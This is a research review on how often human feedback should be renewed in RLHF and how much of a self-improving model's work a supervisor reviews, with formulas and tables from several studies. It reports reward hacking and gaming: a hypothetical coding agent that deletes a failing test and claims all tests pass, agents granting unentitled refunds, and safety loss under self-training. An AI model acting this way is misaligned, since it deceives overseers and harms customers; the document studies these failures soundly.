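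Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) varied the number of preference labels in *RLTHF*. In their method, reinforcement learning from targeted human feedback, a language model first labels the better answer in every pair. A reward model trained on these labels then gives each pair a margin, the score of the answer labelled better minus the score of the other. A large positive margin suggests that the label is right. A margin near or below zero marks a doubtful label, and people judge a batch of those. If the margin is strongly negative, the method reverses the label without human review.

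The researchers trained the next reward model on the human judgements, each counted four times, and on the machine labels that looked most reliable. They repeated this for several rounds on a random quarter of the data, then used the last reward model to label all the data.

The experiments used two public data sets. HH-RLHF has 161,000 pairs of chatbot answers that people compared for helpfulness and harmlessness, and TL;DR has 93,000 pairs of summaries of Reddit posts. One experiment started with labels from the small model GPT-4o mini, and each round added human labels for 1% of the full data set. Accuracy here is the share of pairs on which the reward model agreed with the reference labels.

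| Round | HH-RLHF: human labels so far | Accuracy | TL;DR: human labels so far | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 75.0% | 0 | 74.7% |
| 1 | 1,610 | 79.9% | 930 | 78.1% |
| 2 | 3,220 | 82.7% | 1,860 | 80.7% |
| 3 | 4,830 | 84.7% | 2,790 | 82.5% |
| 4 | 6,440 | 87.6% | 3,720 | 83.3% |
| 5 | 8,050 | 87.7% | 4,650 | 83.7% |

The first 1,610 labels on HH-RLHF raised accuracy by 4.9 percentage points, and the last 1,610 raised it by 0.1. On TL;DR the gain shrank in every round, from 3.4 points to 0.4. Part of this flattening occurred because the researchers discarded the same proportion of doubtful machine labels in every round. They found that strict discarding helps early but limits the model's improvement later. In their main runs, they discarded less strictly as the labels improved and started from the stronger GPT-4o. Accuracy in those runs rose from 74.7% to 89.6% on HH-RLHF with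 human labels for 6% of the pairs, and from 78.8% to 88.0% on TL;DR with 7%.

How the training used the labels mattered as much as their number. In Xu and colleagues' experiments on HH-RLHF, 8,050 human labels raised accuracy by 12.7 points when training counted each one four times and discarded doubtful machine labels, but by only 0.8 points without those two steps. A few human corrections apparently have little effect when mixed with many uncorrected machine labels. Targeting which pairs humans labeled also helped. With GPT-4o's labels as the starting point and human labels for 6% of the pairs, targeting added 15.9 times as much accuracy per human label as random selection on HH-RLHF, and 5.3 times as much on TL;DR.

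The researchers then trained a 3-billion-parameter language model on each set of labels and had Claude 3.5 Sonnet compare each trained model's answers with those of the model before preference training. On HH-RLHF, the trained model won 49.2% of comparisons when all the labels came from a machine, 52.5% when humans labelled a random 6% of the data, 55.7% when they labelled all of it, and 58.1% when they labelled a targeted 6%. On TL;DR, targeting also scored higher than full human labelling, by 62.3% to 60.2%. With 4,000 test prompts, these leads are about twice their standard error, so the evidence that targeting beats full labelling is weaker than the evidence that it comes close.

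The experiments collected no new human labels. They used the data sets' existing labels as "human" judgements, after reversing those that conflicted with the predictions of a reward model trained on all of them. This changed 25% of the labels in HH-RLHF and 20% in TL;DR. The reversal seems to have removed more errors than it introduced, since training on the altered labels gave better win rates. But it also made the reference labels easier for a reward model to reproduce, which probably makes the method look better than it is. Human annotators given only the hardest pairs would probably also make more mistakes.

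Xu and colleagues measured general quality and gave no separate score for harmlessness, although HH-RLHF mixes helpful and harmless answers. Targeting could work worse for safety than for quality, because people rarely see the pairs that the machine labels confidently but wrongly. The method includes a check on confident labels, but it covers less than 0.1% of the data, or at most about 160 pairs of HH-RLHF. If the machine mislabels a certain kind of dangerous answer in one of every 1,000 confident pairs, a random sample of 160 has about an 85% chance of missing the error entirely.

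Google Research (2025) reported a larger reduction in training data on a task closer to safety, classifying ads. *Efficient Training Data Reduction Using High-Fidelity Labels and Human Expertise*, by badmonster, describes the design. A language model first labels ads as clickbait or benign. Clustering then finds similar ads that the model has difficulty distinguishing, and human experts label those.

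*Achieving 10,000x training data reduction with high-fidelity labels*, a summary by the blogger joejoe1313 (2025), reports that about 250 to 450 expert labels, collected over five or six rounds, replaced roughly 100,000 labels from crowd workers, a 220- to 400-fold reduction. A model with 3.25 billion parameters agreed with experts 55–65% better. The 10,000x in the title is the largest reduction reached in Google's production systems.

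The ads experiment changed both who did the labelling and which ads they labelled, so it cannot separate the value of expertise from the value of targeting. If crowd workers share misconceptions about what counts as clickbait, a model trained on even 100,000 of their labels will learn those misconceptions. The comparison also judged models against the experts' own labels, which favours a model trained on expert labels. The reported improvement is in agreement with experts about ads, which would probably lead to fewer harmful ads, but the figure does not measure that effect.

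### Judging every step or only the result

A person checking a ten-line solution to a maths problem can mark only the final answer, which researchers call outcome supervision, or mark every line, which they call process supervision. Marking every line can expose a right answer that rests on bad reasoning. Uesato and colleagues (2022) compared the two methods on maths word problems.

In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman and colleagues (2023) had people check every step of a model's solutions to maths problems, then used these labels to train a verifier, which rates candidate solutions. According to *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023), success at maths was about 8% better than with a verifier trained on final answers. A program had checked those answers, so the 8% is better read as the effect of adding human work than as the effect of dividing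 the same amount of work more finely.

Step labels can also come from a model. Hou and colleagues had a model finish each solution several times from a given step and labelled that step with the share of answers that were correct. In maths, the subject the step labels covered, reward models trained this way consistently beat ones trained on final answers. Outside maths, the results were mixed. The smaller reward model did better on programming and worse on science questions, and the larger one did the opposite. Step labels in one subject therefore may not help much in another.

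*Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (Jia, Rakhlin and Xie, 2025) examines whether learning from feedback on results is inherently harder than learning from feedback on each step. It may be harder because a verdict on a whole run does not show which steps were responsible. The paper's method fits a rule for scoring single steps so that the scores in each run add up as closely as possible to the run's verdict. A learning algorithm built for step-level feedback can then use these inferred scores.

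Suppose each run has H steps, n runs have received verdicts, and the method chooses among M candidate scoring rules. Let J be the true average score of some new way of acting, and Ĵ the average that the inferred scores predict for it. The theorem states that, except with a small probability δ,

|Ĵ − J| ≤ c · H^(3/2) · √[C · ln(M/δ) / n],

where c is a fixed constant. The number of runs is under a square root once more. If runs become twice as long and C stays the same, keeping the same limit takes eight times as many. That is expensive, but the requirement grows as a power of the run's length and not exponentially, which is what Jia and colleagues mean when they conclude that results are no harder to learn from "up to polynomial factors". The theorem leaves room for a practical advantage of 8%, or a much larger one. They suspect that where step labels do better in experiments, the learning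 algorithms are at fault.

The quantity C measures how well the old runs cover the new behaviour. It is the largest ratio, across all situations and actions, of how often the new system takes an action in a situation to how often the old one did. For example, a task might have 20 steps with two options at each, where the situation at a step does not depend on earlier choices. If the old system chose at random, it took each option half the time, so C is at most 2, but it had only about a one-in-a-million chance of producing any given complete sequence of choices. The theorem shows that learning from results does not need enough data to cover whole sequences, although earlier analyses suggested it might.

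If the new system does something that never occurred in the old runs, C is infinite and the guarantee is useless. The guarantee can also become very weak for language models if the "situation" is all the text written so far, because the last situation and action then identify the entire run, and covering single steps becomes as hard as covering whole sequences. Step-level learning has the same problem, so the two kinds of feedback remain comparable, but both may lack a useful guarantee. As a model changes during training, its behavior moves away from its old runs, which is one reason to collect new labels.

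The theorem also requires that the runs be independent, that the true scoring rule be among the M candidates, and that the verdict on a run equal the sum of its steps' true values. The last condition is the most doubtful for safety. Suppose a coding agent deletes a failing test and then reports that every test passes. A reviewer who sees only the report gives the run full marks, and the scores inferred for each step may credit the deletion. More verdicts like this would make the agent more likely to delete tests, whereas a person who read the steps could have marked the deletion down.

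## How often must human feedback be renewed during training?

### How feedback goes stale

A correct label can become less useful during training because the model stops producing outputs like the one that was labeled. Suppose a company's model drafts replies to complaints, and people compare pairs of its drafts. The drafts are 50 to 150 words long, and the longer ones tend to be better because they address more of the complaint. A reward model trained on these comparisons therefore gives longer replies higher scores. When the company trains the drafting model to raise these scores, its replies grow to 200 words and then to 400. Nobody has compared replies of that length, so the reward model extrapolates from the shorter ones, and its scores keep rising even where customers would prefer something shorter. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) use answer length to illustrate the same failure in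 *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, and they had seen overlong answers in their own experiments.

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a book on the method, lists two main challenges with preference data: the cost and complexity of collecting it, and the need to collect it on the outputs of the model being trained. The second makes the first worse, because each time the feedback is renewed, the company must collect new data on the current model's outputs.

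A developer could update the model after every comparison, but updating a language model is expensive, so developers collect a large batch of comparisons before each update. *Online Iterative Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with General Preference Model* (2024) calls this iterative RLHF. Schlaginhaufen, Ouhamma and Kamgarpour point out in *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) that batches also let many people label at the same time.

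### Overoptimisation

Researchers had often seen overoptimisation before 2022 but had not measured it carefully, because that takes many human labels. Gao and colleagues replaced human labellers with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters and treated its scores as the truth. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and the researchers used 90% of them to train smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then trained a language model against one of these smaller models. The smaller model's score kept climbing, while the gold score rose and then fell.

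They measured how far training had moved the language model by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. This is the average of log[π(y)/π₀(y)] over the new model's answers y, where π(y) and π₀(y) are the probabilities that the new and the original model give to an answer. If d is the square root of this divergence, the gold score after reinforcement learning closely followed

R(d) = d(α − β log d).

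Here α sets the initial benefit of training and β sets how fast the benefit wears off. The score peaks at a distance of d = e^(α/β − 1). With the invented values α = 1 and β = 0.25, the peak is 5.0 at a distance of 20. By a distance of 55, the score has fallen back to zero and all the gains from training are lost.

The same problem occurs with real human labels and in methods that have no separate reward model. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) split a set of human comparisons in half and trained one reward model on each half. They then trained a language model against one reward model and scored it with both. The two scores agreed until about 150,000 training samples and then diverged. Some newer methods train the language model directly on preferences, without a reward model. *Scaling Laws for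 Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the same formula fits these methods when GPT-4 judged quality.

Gao and colleagues attribute most of β to answers outside the range of the reward model's training data, which is the part that fresh labels can fix. They used their formula to predict the effect of renewal. If developers cover the same total distance d in k equal rounds, with a new reward model for each, the final score is

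R = d(α − β log d + β log k).

So k rounds add β · d · log k, and doubling the number of rounds always adds the same amount. The table continues the invented example with a total distance of 20.

| Rounds | Final true score | Gain per extra round |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0 | – |
| 2 | 8.5 | 3.5 |
| 4 | 12.0 | 1.7 |
| 8 | 15.4 | 0.9 |

The prediction assumes that distances add up across rounds and that α and β stay the same in each. Gao and colleagues expected it to fail beyond some number of rounds and left the experiment to others. Because β depends on how many labels a reward model is trained on, keeping it constant probably takes as many labels in every round as in the first, so eight rounds would need about eight times as many labels as one. If the total number of labels is fixed, the formula overestimates the benefit of adding rounds.

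A different way to pose the question is to ask how far training can safely go on one batch of labels. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, answer it with a simple model in which the quality of possible answers follows a bell curve. M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, so a system that has learned everything from them can do no better than to pick the best of those. If the spread of quality is σ and the KL divergence may be at most K, the gain in true quality is at most

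σ √(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}),

where p is the share of answers that are relevant to a given prompt. With p = 1 and no limit on K, the most a system can gain is 4.5σ from 10,000 comparisons, 4.6σ from 20,000 and 5.4σ from a million. The useful divergence K grows only with the logarithm of M, so doubling it takes roughly the square of the original number of comparisons. In experiments with a 70-billion-parameter reward model as labeller and up to 300,000 comparisons, a law of this form explained 97% to 99% of the variation in true reward.

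The theorem assumes that developers choose which answers to pair without knowing anything about their quality, and in the experiments one fixed model wrote all the answers. Renewing feedback violates that assumption in a way that helps developers, because a second round can compare answers from the improved model. Those answers are better on average, so the second round adds labels for kinds of answers that had few or no labels in the first.

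### Weekly updates at Anthropic and Meta

Bai and colleagues at Anthropic renewed their human feedback roughly once a week. Crowdworkers talked to the latest models and chose between two answers at each turn. The researchers added the new comparisons to all the earlier ones, retrained the reward model and trained a new language model against it. This kind of training makes a model's answers less varied, so they had the crowdworkers use several versions during the same period.

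The weekly updated models produced answers that were better and harder to rank. The final reward model agreed with people on 74% of comparisons between the initial models' answers, but on only 67% of comparisons between the updated models' answers. Bai and colleagues found this encouraging because the new labels covered the high-quality answers on which earlier reward models had been least reliable.

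However, fresh labels did not solve every problem. At an earlier stage, many of Anthropic's models answered any remotely sensitive question with the same exaggerated advice to seek therapy or professional help. Bai and colleagues attributed this to overoptimising for harmlessness. For their harmlessness data, they asked crowdworkers to pick the *more* harmful of two answers, so the models learned what to avoid but not how to reply well to a harmful request. Asking crowdworkers the same question every week would not have taught the models this. Training on a larger share of ordinary requests for help partly fixed the problem.

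Meta also collected more than 1.4 million comparisons, in weekly batches, and trained five successive versions of its Llama 2 chat model with RLHF. According to *Llama 2* (2023), a reward model's accuracy can fall quickly when the language model's outputs change, so it is important to gather new comparisons using the latest version before each round of tuning. Meta checked its reward models against a more general one and saw no sign of overoptimisation. The researchers suspected that the repeated updates had helped to prevent it.

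Meta's experience also shows a danger in training only on the newest data. Up to the third version, the developers fine-tuned each model only on answers sampled from the previous version. The third version was worse than earlier ones at writing rhyming lines. The developers then added the best answers from all earlier versions to the training data. They say this solved the problem, but they published no figures.

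Neither company compared weekly updates with daily or monthly ones. Their schedules are evidence of what was practical in 2022 and 2023, but they don't show whether a longer interval would have worked as well.

### Four rounds with a simulated labeller

In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) ran the kind of experiment that Gao and colleagues had not run. They used a reward model with 7 billion parameters to simulate the human labeller. The language model being trained had 410 million parameters, and the reward models trained on the simulated labels had 70 million or 160 million. In each of four rounds, the current language model wrote two answers to each of 1,000 instructions, the simulated labeller chose between them, and the researchers trained a new reward model and then a new language model. They ran nearly every variant with eight random seeds,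 and one with four. They evaluated the language models by the simulated labeller's score on 2,000 unseen instructions, which measures general answer quality, not safety.

A developer who works in rounds must decide what to carry over from one round to the next. The study compared several options for each part of the system.

| What to carry over | Options | Most reliable option |
|---|---|---|
| Labels | only the newest 1,000; an equal sample from every round, 1,000 in all; all labels so far | all labels so far |
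| Reward models | only the newest; the average or lowest score of all of them; one model with their averaged weights | little difference with small reward models |
| Starting point for the language model | the original model; the previous round's model; a blend of the previous round's start and result | the original model |

With one round of feedback, the true score collapsed once the KL divergence passed about 200, and it eventually fell below zero. After four rounds, the score stayed positive even at high divergence with all three ways of handling the labels, as long as each round restarted from the original model. Pooling all the labels gave the highest scores, especially at divergences between 50 and 200, and was already ahead in the second round.

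For most methods, gains shrank after three rounds, as the new reward models came closer to the simulated labeller and left less to correct. Some overoptimisation remained after the fourth round with every method tested. Part of it was not visible in the average scores. When Wolf and colleagues compared the full distributions of scores from the trained reward model and the simulated labeller, the gap between them still widened at high divergence in every round.

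The starting point mattered because overoptimisation carried over from one round to the next. If the researchers continued from a model that had already overoptimised, fresh labels did not fix it, and its average true score never rose above zero in the third and fourth rounds. Blending improved steadily but could not repair the worst runs either. Going back to the original model avoids this problem, but each round then has to relearn everything from the start. Late feedback may therefore be much less useful to a developer than the same feedback given before the model goes wrong.

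Larger reward models changed some of these results. By the fourth round, combining the scores of several 160-million-parameter reward models worked nearly as well as pooling all the labels. All the models in the study are tiny by current standards, and the plateau after three rounds could well come earlier or later with large ones.

### Fresh labels or more labels?

The study confounds renewing feedback with collecting more of it. The researchers had 1,000 labels in the first round and 4,000 by the fourth, so the main result doesn't show which of the two caused the improvement. The number of labels probably mattered a lot in this range. Gao and colleagues found that reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance, regardless of model size. If the same holds for the models that Wolf and colleagues used, their first round fell below that threshold,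 and the pooled labels reached it in the second.

Two of the variants partly separate the effect of fresher labels from the effect of more labels. When the researchers used only the newest labels, or an equal sample from every round, the fourth reward model learned from 1,000 labels, just as the first one had. Both variants still did much better than a single round, so fresh labels seem to be more useful than old ones. Pooling all the labels did even better, which suggests that the number of labels also matters. But both variants depended on the other 3,000 labels, which had helped train the models that wrote the newest answers. The comparison lacks a run that uses all 4,000 labels on the original model's answers.

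Bai and colleagues came close to such a test with human judges. They trained one model on about 44,000 comparisons of answers from their initial models, and another on the same total, with about 15,000 comparisons from each of three stages: the initial models, models whose answers an early reward model had filtered, and the weekly updated models. All other settings were identical, and crowdworkers clearly preferred the second model. This is the best evidence that the timing of human labels matters apart from their number. However, it covers only helpfulness, and the weekly updated models had already been trained on many earlier labels that are not counted in the 44,000. The experiment therefore shows that models learn more from labels on newer answers, but it does not show that a company that can collect only 44,000 labels should spread them over several rounds.

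A test that isolated frequency would fix the total number of labels and vary only how they are split into rounds. One group of models would get 4,000 labels in a single round, and others would get two rounds of 2,000, four of 1,000 or eight of 500. Every group would pool its labels across rounds and receive the same amount of training on the same kinds of prompts. People would then score the final models separately for helpfulness and safety. An intermediate number of rounds could easily work best, because a single round collects labels only on the original model's outputs, while eight rounds give the first reward model only 500 labels to learn from. Training against that reward model may push the language model in a bad direction that later rounds cannot undo.

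*Learning Preference Adaptation for Large Language Model Personalization via Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) studies a system that turns feedback into written rules for adapting answers to a user. With the number of updates held fixed, batches of 5 pieces of feedback improved performance on 4 of 13 tasks, batches of 10 on 7, and batches of 20 on 11. With batches of 5, the average result was slightly worse than with no adaptation, because each update depended too much on a few examples. Performance on most tasks stabilized within five updates. These results suggest that very small batches can be harmful, but they don't isolate the effect of frequency, because larger batches also supplied more feedback per update.

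*Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) keeps the answers fixed and updates only the choice of which pairs to label, 50 at a time. One method that did not use the labels it had already received did well at first but then had trouble improving. Another, which chose pairs the current reward model was uncertain about, started slowly but caught up with the best. The experiment shows a benefit from using feedback along the way, but it does not measure the effect of staleness because the answers never change.

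Developers can also refresh the answers without having people label all of them. In each round of *AERO* (2026), the latest model writes 20 answers to each prompt. A trusted labeller labels the pairs of answers on which a group of reward models disagrees, and the group labels the rest. The language model learns from both sets of labels, but the reward models learn only from the trusted ones, because training on their own guesses would gradually corrupt them.

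Repeated rounds of feedback from real people are rare outside the companies. *Improving Multimodal Interactive Agents with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) describes two rounds of feedback on an agent that builds towers in a virtual world, starting with 55,000 recorded episodes. The researchers pooled the data from both rounds and described how best to alternate training and data collection as an open question. None of these experiments compares different numbers of rounds while keeping the total number of human labels fixed.

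### How few updates are enough when nothing changes

Mathematicians have solved a simpler version of the problem, in which the options stay the same. A program chooses between two options T times, for example between two fixed templates for a reply. Each choice brings a noisy reward, and the regret is again the shortfall from always using the better option. The choices are divided into M batches, and the program receives the results of each batch only when it ends. Every choice brings a result, so labels are plentiful, unlike in label-efficient prediction. Only the number of times the program can act on its results is limited.

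Perchet, Rigollet and colleagues (2015), in *Batched bandit problems*, had clinical trials in mind, where doctors treat patients in groups. Their program tries both options equally often in the first batch and then runs a statistical test. If one option is clearly better, the program uses it from then on, and otherwise it tests both again in the next batch. Before the last batch it commits to whichever has the higher average. Apart from constants and logarithmic factors, the regret is at most

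T^(1/(2 − 2^(1−M))),

and no method with M batches can do much better in the worst case. For a million decisions, the main term works out as follows.

| Batches | Updates between batches | Exponent | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 2/3 | 10,000 |
| 3 | 2 | 4/7 | 2,700 |
| 4 | 3 | 8/15 | 1,600 |
| 5 | 4 | 16/31 | 1,250 |
| 1,000,000 | 999,999 | 1/2 | 1,000 |

The second update saves 7,300 units of reward, the third 1,100 and the fourth 350. All updates after the fourth could together save only another 250.

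The batches have to be very unequal in size for this to work. After t trials, a program can detect only differences larger than about 1/√t. If it has three batches that end after t₁, t₂ and T decisions, the possible loss is about t₁ in the first, t₂/√t₁ in the second and T/√t₂ in the third. These losses are equal when t₁ is about 2,700 and t₂ about 139,000. So the program should update once very early and once more after 14% of the decisions, and then needs no further updates.

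Each extra batch moves the exponent about half of the remaining way to 1/2. A program that faces a trillion decisions instead of a million therefore needs only one more batch to come about as close to constant updating, and the necessary number of batches is of order log log T. When one option is clearly better, constant updating achieves a much lower regret, and matching it takes more batches. *Batched Multi-armed Bandits Problem* (2019) puts the number at order log T, and log T is about 14 for a million decisions. The bound for this case in *Regret Bounds for Batched Bandits* (2019) contains a factor of T^(1/M), where M is the number of batches. For a million decisions, this factor is 1,000 with two batches, 10 with six and 2.7 with fourteen.

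All of this assumes that each option's rewards stay the same, so that a result from the first batch is just as informative at the end. RLHF violates this assumption by design because, even if customers' preferences stay the same, each round of training replaces the model's replies with new ones that nobody has judged.

Suppose the million decisions fall into ten stretches of 100,000, and a change at the start of each makes all earlier results worthless. With three batches per stretch, the regret is about 720 per stretch and 7,200 in total, compared with 2,700 in the fixed case. The program needs 30 batches instead of three, because the number of updates now grows in proportion to the number of changes. Real training is less extreme because old labels keep some of their value, as the success of pooling in Wolf and colleagues' experiments shows. Still, developers cause most of these changes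 by training the model, so they would do better to time new feedback by how much the model has changed since the last labels than to collect it on a fixed schedule.

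## What happens when more steps of a self-improving system are reviewed?

In RLHF, developers decide when a model moves on to new training data. A self-improving model generates its own data at every step, so a supervisor has to choose how much of it to review. ANCHOR, the experiment that varies this share most directly, uses a language model instead of people as the supervisor. In *Towards Healthy Evolution*, Shi, He and colleagues (2026) had Qwen3-30B-A3B, a 30-billion-parameter model, comment on the work of smaller models that were training themselves. They raised the share reviewed from 0% to 100% and concluded that supervision brings nearly its full benefit at 30% to 40%.

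A supervisor of this kind doesn't tire, so its accuracy should be the same at every review rate. If the benefit levels off, the cause must be how the loop uses the comments or how the researchers measured the result.

### A loop that sets its own exercises

Shi and colleagues added their supervisor to two existing loops that train models without human examples, Absolute Zero Reasoner (AZR) and R-Zero. Each training step runs roughly as follows.

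1. A proposer draws on a pool of earlier tasks and writes new ones, each with a question and a reference answer in code.
2. A validator discards tasks that are unusable.
3. A solver reasons through each remaining task and gives an answer.
4. A verifier runs the code and records a 1 if the answer agrees with the reference and a 0 if it does not.
5. The loop updates the proposer and the solver by reinforcement learning, and changes the task pool.

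In one logged task, for instance, the model had to invent ten varied inputs for a function that reverses a list of numbers and adds them up. The reward for a task is

r = λ₁ · r(difficulty) + λ₂ · r(correctness),

where λ₁ and λ₂ are fixed weights. The difficulty term favours tasks near the limit of what the solver can manage, and the correctness term favours answers that the verifier accepts. Neither term measures safety, so a careless program that passes earns as much as a careful one.

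### What self-training does to safety

A model can lose some of its earlier safety training in such a loop. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025) compared models before and after self-training and found that safety declined in every model trained on its own data. The decline built up gradually over the steps. SEAgent, an agent that operates a computer, also became less safe in most categories of risk after training on a curriculum it generated itself. Changes to an agent's memory, tools and workflow can have similar effects even if its parameters stay the same, and the paper reports problems in agents built on leading commercial models.

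The losses in Shi and colleagues' own experiments were less uniform. They measured resistance to reward hacking and attack success, the average rate at which models failed on three sets of harmful requests. After unsupervised self-training, five of the six models were less resistant to reward hacking, but attack success rose in only three and fell in the others. In R-Zero-8B, the 8-billion-parameter model trained with R-Zero, resistance dropped from 61.0% to 34.1%, while attack success improved from 19.2% to 12.8%.

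AZR-Coder-3B, a small coding model, changed in the opposite direction. Attack success rose from 15.6% to 24.1%, almost entirely because its error rate on one of the three sets, SaladBench, rose from 23.0% to 47.1%. Its resistance to reward hacking improved slightly. Safety can therefore worsen on one measure while improving on another, and supervision that repairs one kind of damage may not help where that damage hasn't occurred.

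*SEABench* (2026), a benchmark for agents that rewrite their own memory and skills, raises a further doubt about the earlier work on misevolution. Comparing an agent before and after self-evolution shows that it became less safe overall, but not that self-evolution caused particular failures, which could be due to chance. The same caution applies to the smaller before-and-after differences in Shi and colleagues' results. Their comparison of supervised with unsupervised training partly avoids this problem because both versions go through the loop.

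### From comments to instructions

ANCHOR divides each training step into five phases that the supervisor can review: the task, the plan, the reasoning, the output and the execution result. The supervisor reviews each phase at random with probability f, the review rate. In most of the experiments, f was the same for all phases.

For the first four phases, the supervisor writes comments. It may point out errors, risks and inefficiencies, but it may not supply the right answer or working code. For the execution results, the feedback is simply a set of statistics on how many answers in the batch passed. A language model then condenses the feedback into a batch summary and merges this with the instructions that the proposer and solver receive at the next step. If cₜ is the accumulated feedback in the instructions at step t and bₜ is the new summary, the update is

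cₜ₊₁ = Γ(cₜ, bₜ),

where Γ stands for the model that does the merging.

The supervisor's comments can affect training only by changing what the proposer and solver write, because the comments aren't part of the reward. Reinforcement learning then strengthens whatever earns a reward. In the first step of one run, the supervisor objected that a plan described the same function in two contradictory ways. The resulting summary included a general warning about conflicting function definitions, so a comment on one plan became advice for all later tasks.

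The supervisor can also order a retry. Under its rules, it should do so for serious flaws in a plan and for security problems, such as code that runs commands directly on the operating system.

### Full review, a fixed prompt and no review

ANCHOR works largely by adding text to the instructions, so any sensible warning might have worked as well. Shi and colleagues tested this with a fixed prompt, which stays the same throughout training. The table compares this prompt with the unsupervised loop and with supervision at f = 1. All figures are percentages. Lower is better for attack success, and higher is better for resistance.

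| Model | Attack success, loop alone | Attack success, fixed prompt | Attack success, full review | Resistance, loop alone | Resistance, fixed prompt | Resistance, full review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AZR-Coder-3B | 24.1 | 23.5 | 22.5 | 58.5 | 56.1 | 58.5 |
| AZR-7B | 19.7 | 19.6 | 19.1 | 36.6 | 41.5 | 46.3 |
| AZR-Coder-7B | 21.1 | 19.7 | 16.2 | 53.7 | 58.5 | 61.0 |
| AZR-Coder-14B | 15.6 | 15.0 | 13.9 | 65.9 | 68.3 | 70.7 |
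| R-Zero-4B | 16.0 | 14.1 | 10.0 | 29.3 | 39.0 | 53.7 |
| R-Zero-8B | 12.8 | 11.2 | 7.9 | 34.1 | 43.9 | 73.2 |

Full review beat the fixed prompt on both measures for all six models. On R-Zero-8B, the prompt alone produced about a third of the total fall in attack success and a quarter of the gain in resistance, so most of the benefit came from feedback that changed during training. The gains were much smaller for the other models. AZR-Coder-3B ended with the same resistance as without supervision, and its attack success was only 1.6 percentage points lower, still well above the 15.6% measured before self-training. Three of the six models ended less resistant than they started, even though the supervisor reviewed every phase of every step.

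The 41 cases in the resistance test come from sales, customer service and finance (ten each) and medicine (eleven), so each case accounts for 2.4 percentage points of the result. In every case, the agent receives a made-up memory of three successes and three failures, followed by a new request. The customer-service memory, for example, records that refunds satisfied customers 99.5% of the time, while explaining company policy satisfied them 2% of the time. An agent that has learned to pursue high scores will offer refunds to customers who are not entitled to them.

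On R-Zero-8B, supervision raised the number of cases passed from 14 to 30, a gain of nearly four times the standard error if the two results are treated as independent. The rise from 12 to 22 on R-Zero-4B is a little over twice its standard error. The four AZR models gained between zero and four cases, which could easily be due to chance. None of the six models passed fewer cases with supervision, which is some evidence that it helps, but the evidence for a large effect on reward hacking comes from the two R-Zero models.

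GPT-5 graded the answers, with human checks, and some of the published examples are hard to interpret. In one test, a customer asked how to buy shoes. The unsupervised AZR-7B offered a discount, then invented more customer messages demanding refunds and granted them. GPT-5 marked this as unsafe because of the refunds. This was bad behaviour, but part of the problem was that the model failed to stop writing.

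Another request was for a system that emails people daily from changing accounts while posing as important figures. Without supervision, AZR-7B gave a detailed plan. The supervised version gave only reminders about consent and email law, then wrote that "these steps" would result in a legitimate campaign, although it had listed no steps. This answer is less harmful than the plan and received the safest score, but it reads more like a broken answer than a refusal.

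### Which feedback mattered most

The supervisor reviews five things, and a developer who can't review them all would want to know which to keep. Shi and colleagues removed the feedback on one phase at a time from AZR-Coder-7B and R-Zero-8B and measured the average change across five scores: coding, maths, attack success, resistance to reward hacking, and GPT-5's harmfulness rating of the models' answers.

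| Feedback removed | Average loss of performance |
|---|---|
| Execution results | 14.3% |
| Reasoning | 6.2% |
| Task | 5.2% |
| Plan | 3.1% |
| Output | 1.7% |

The names are easy to confuse because Shi and colleagues also describe the most effective feedback as supervision of "output verification". This term refers to the verifier's results, not the comments on the output itself, which mattered least.

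The most valuable feedback was thus a count of passes and failures, which an ordinary program can easily produce for every task. *Agentic Evolution*, a survey based on nearly 100 studies, similarly found that autonomous self-improvement works best where a deterministic verifier, independent of the system, can check the work. Without such a verifier, systems that rely on their own judgements improve less and less and may get worse. Human judgement matters more in those areas, but the survey describes it as rare and says it supplies limited information.

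The losses in the table combine two measures of ordinary skill with two safety measures and a harmfulness rating, so the table is not a ranking for safety. Comments on the output, for example, could matter more for data leaks than for maths.

### Raising the review rate from 0 to 1

For the same two models, Shi and colleagues then varied the review rate in steps of 0.1. They report a peak at 0.4 for AZR-Coder-7B and at 0.3 for R-Zero-8B, followed by a plateau up to about 0.8. Above that, more supervision brought little benefit. They recommend a rate in the middle of the range.

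They plotted these results using what they call the frequency-gain ratio,

δ(f, f′) = [s(f′) − s(f)] / [s(f) · (f′ − f)],

where s(f) is the average of the five scores at review rate f, and f′ is a higher rate. This is the marginal return divided by the current score. If the average rises from 50 to 53 when the review rate goes from 0 to 0.1, the ratio is 3 / (50 × 0.1) = 0.6.

It isn't clear which rates the plotted ratio compares. Shi and colleagues say f′ − f was 0.1, which implies that each rate is compared with the one just below it. But they also say the ratio shows how performance develops "cumulatively" as supervision increases from zero, which suggests that every rate is compared with no supervision. The invented scores below, which start at 50 without supervision, show how much the two readings differ.

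| Review rate | Average score | Total gain | Ratio, compared with the previous rate | Ratio, compared with zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 53 | 3 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 0.2 | 56 | 6 | 0.57 | 0.60 |
| 0.3 | 59 | 9 | 0.54 | 0.60 |
| 0.4 | 60 | 10 | 0.17 | 0.50 |
| 0.8 | 60 | 10 | 0.00 | 0.25 |
| 1.0 | 60 | 10 | 0.00 | 0.20 |

In this example, the total gain rises to 0.4 and then plateaus, and it is the only measure with the shape that Shi and colleagues describe. The ratio between successive review rates falls to zero. The ratio measured from zero reviews keeps shrinking because the same gain is spread over more reviews.

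If each point on the published curve compares a review rate with the one before it, the peak marks the step that added most, and the total gain keeps rising as long as the ratio is above zero. If each point compares a rate with no review, the peak marks the largest gain per review, and a level stretch from 0.4 to 0.8 would mean that the total gain had doubled. So a plateau indicates saturation only if the ratio compares successive rates and is close to zero there. The conclusion that gains are nearly complete at 0.3 to 0.4 may well be right, but it depends on which comparison the curve shows, and the definition leaves that unclear.

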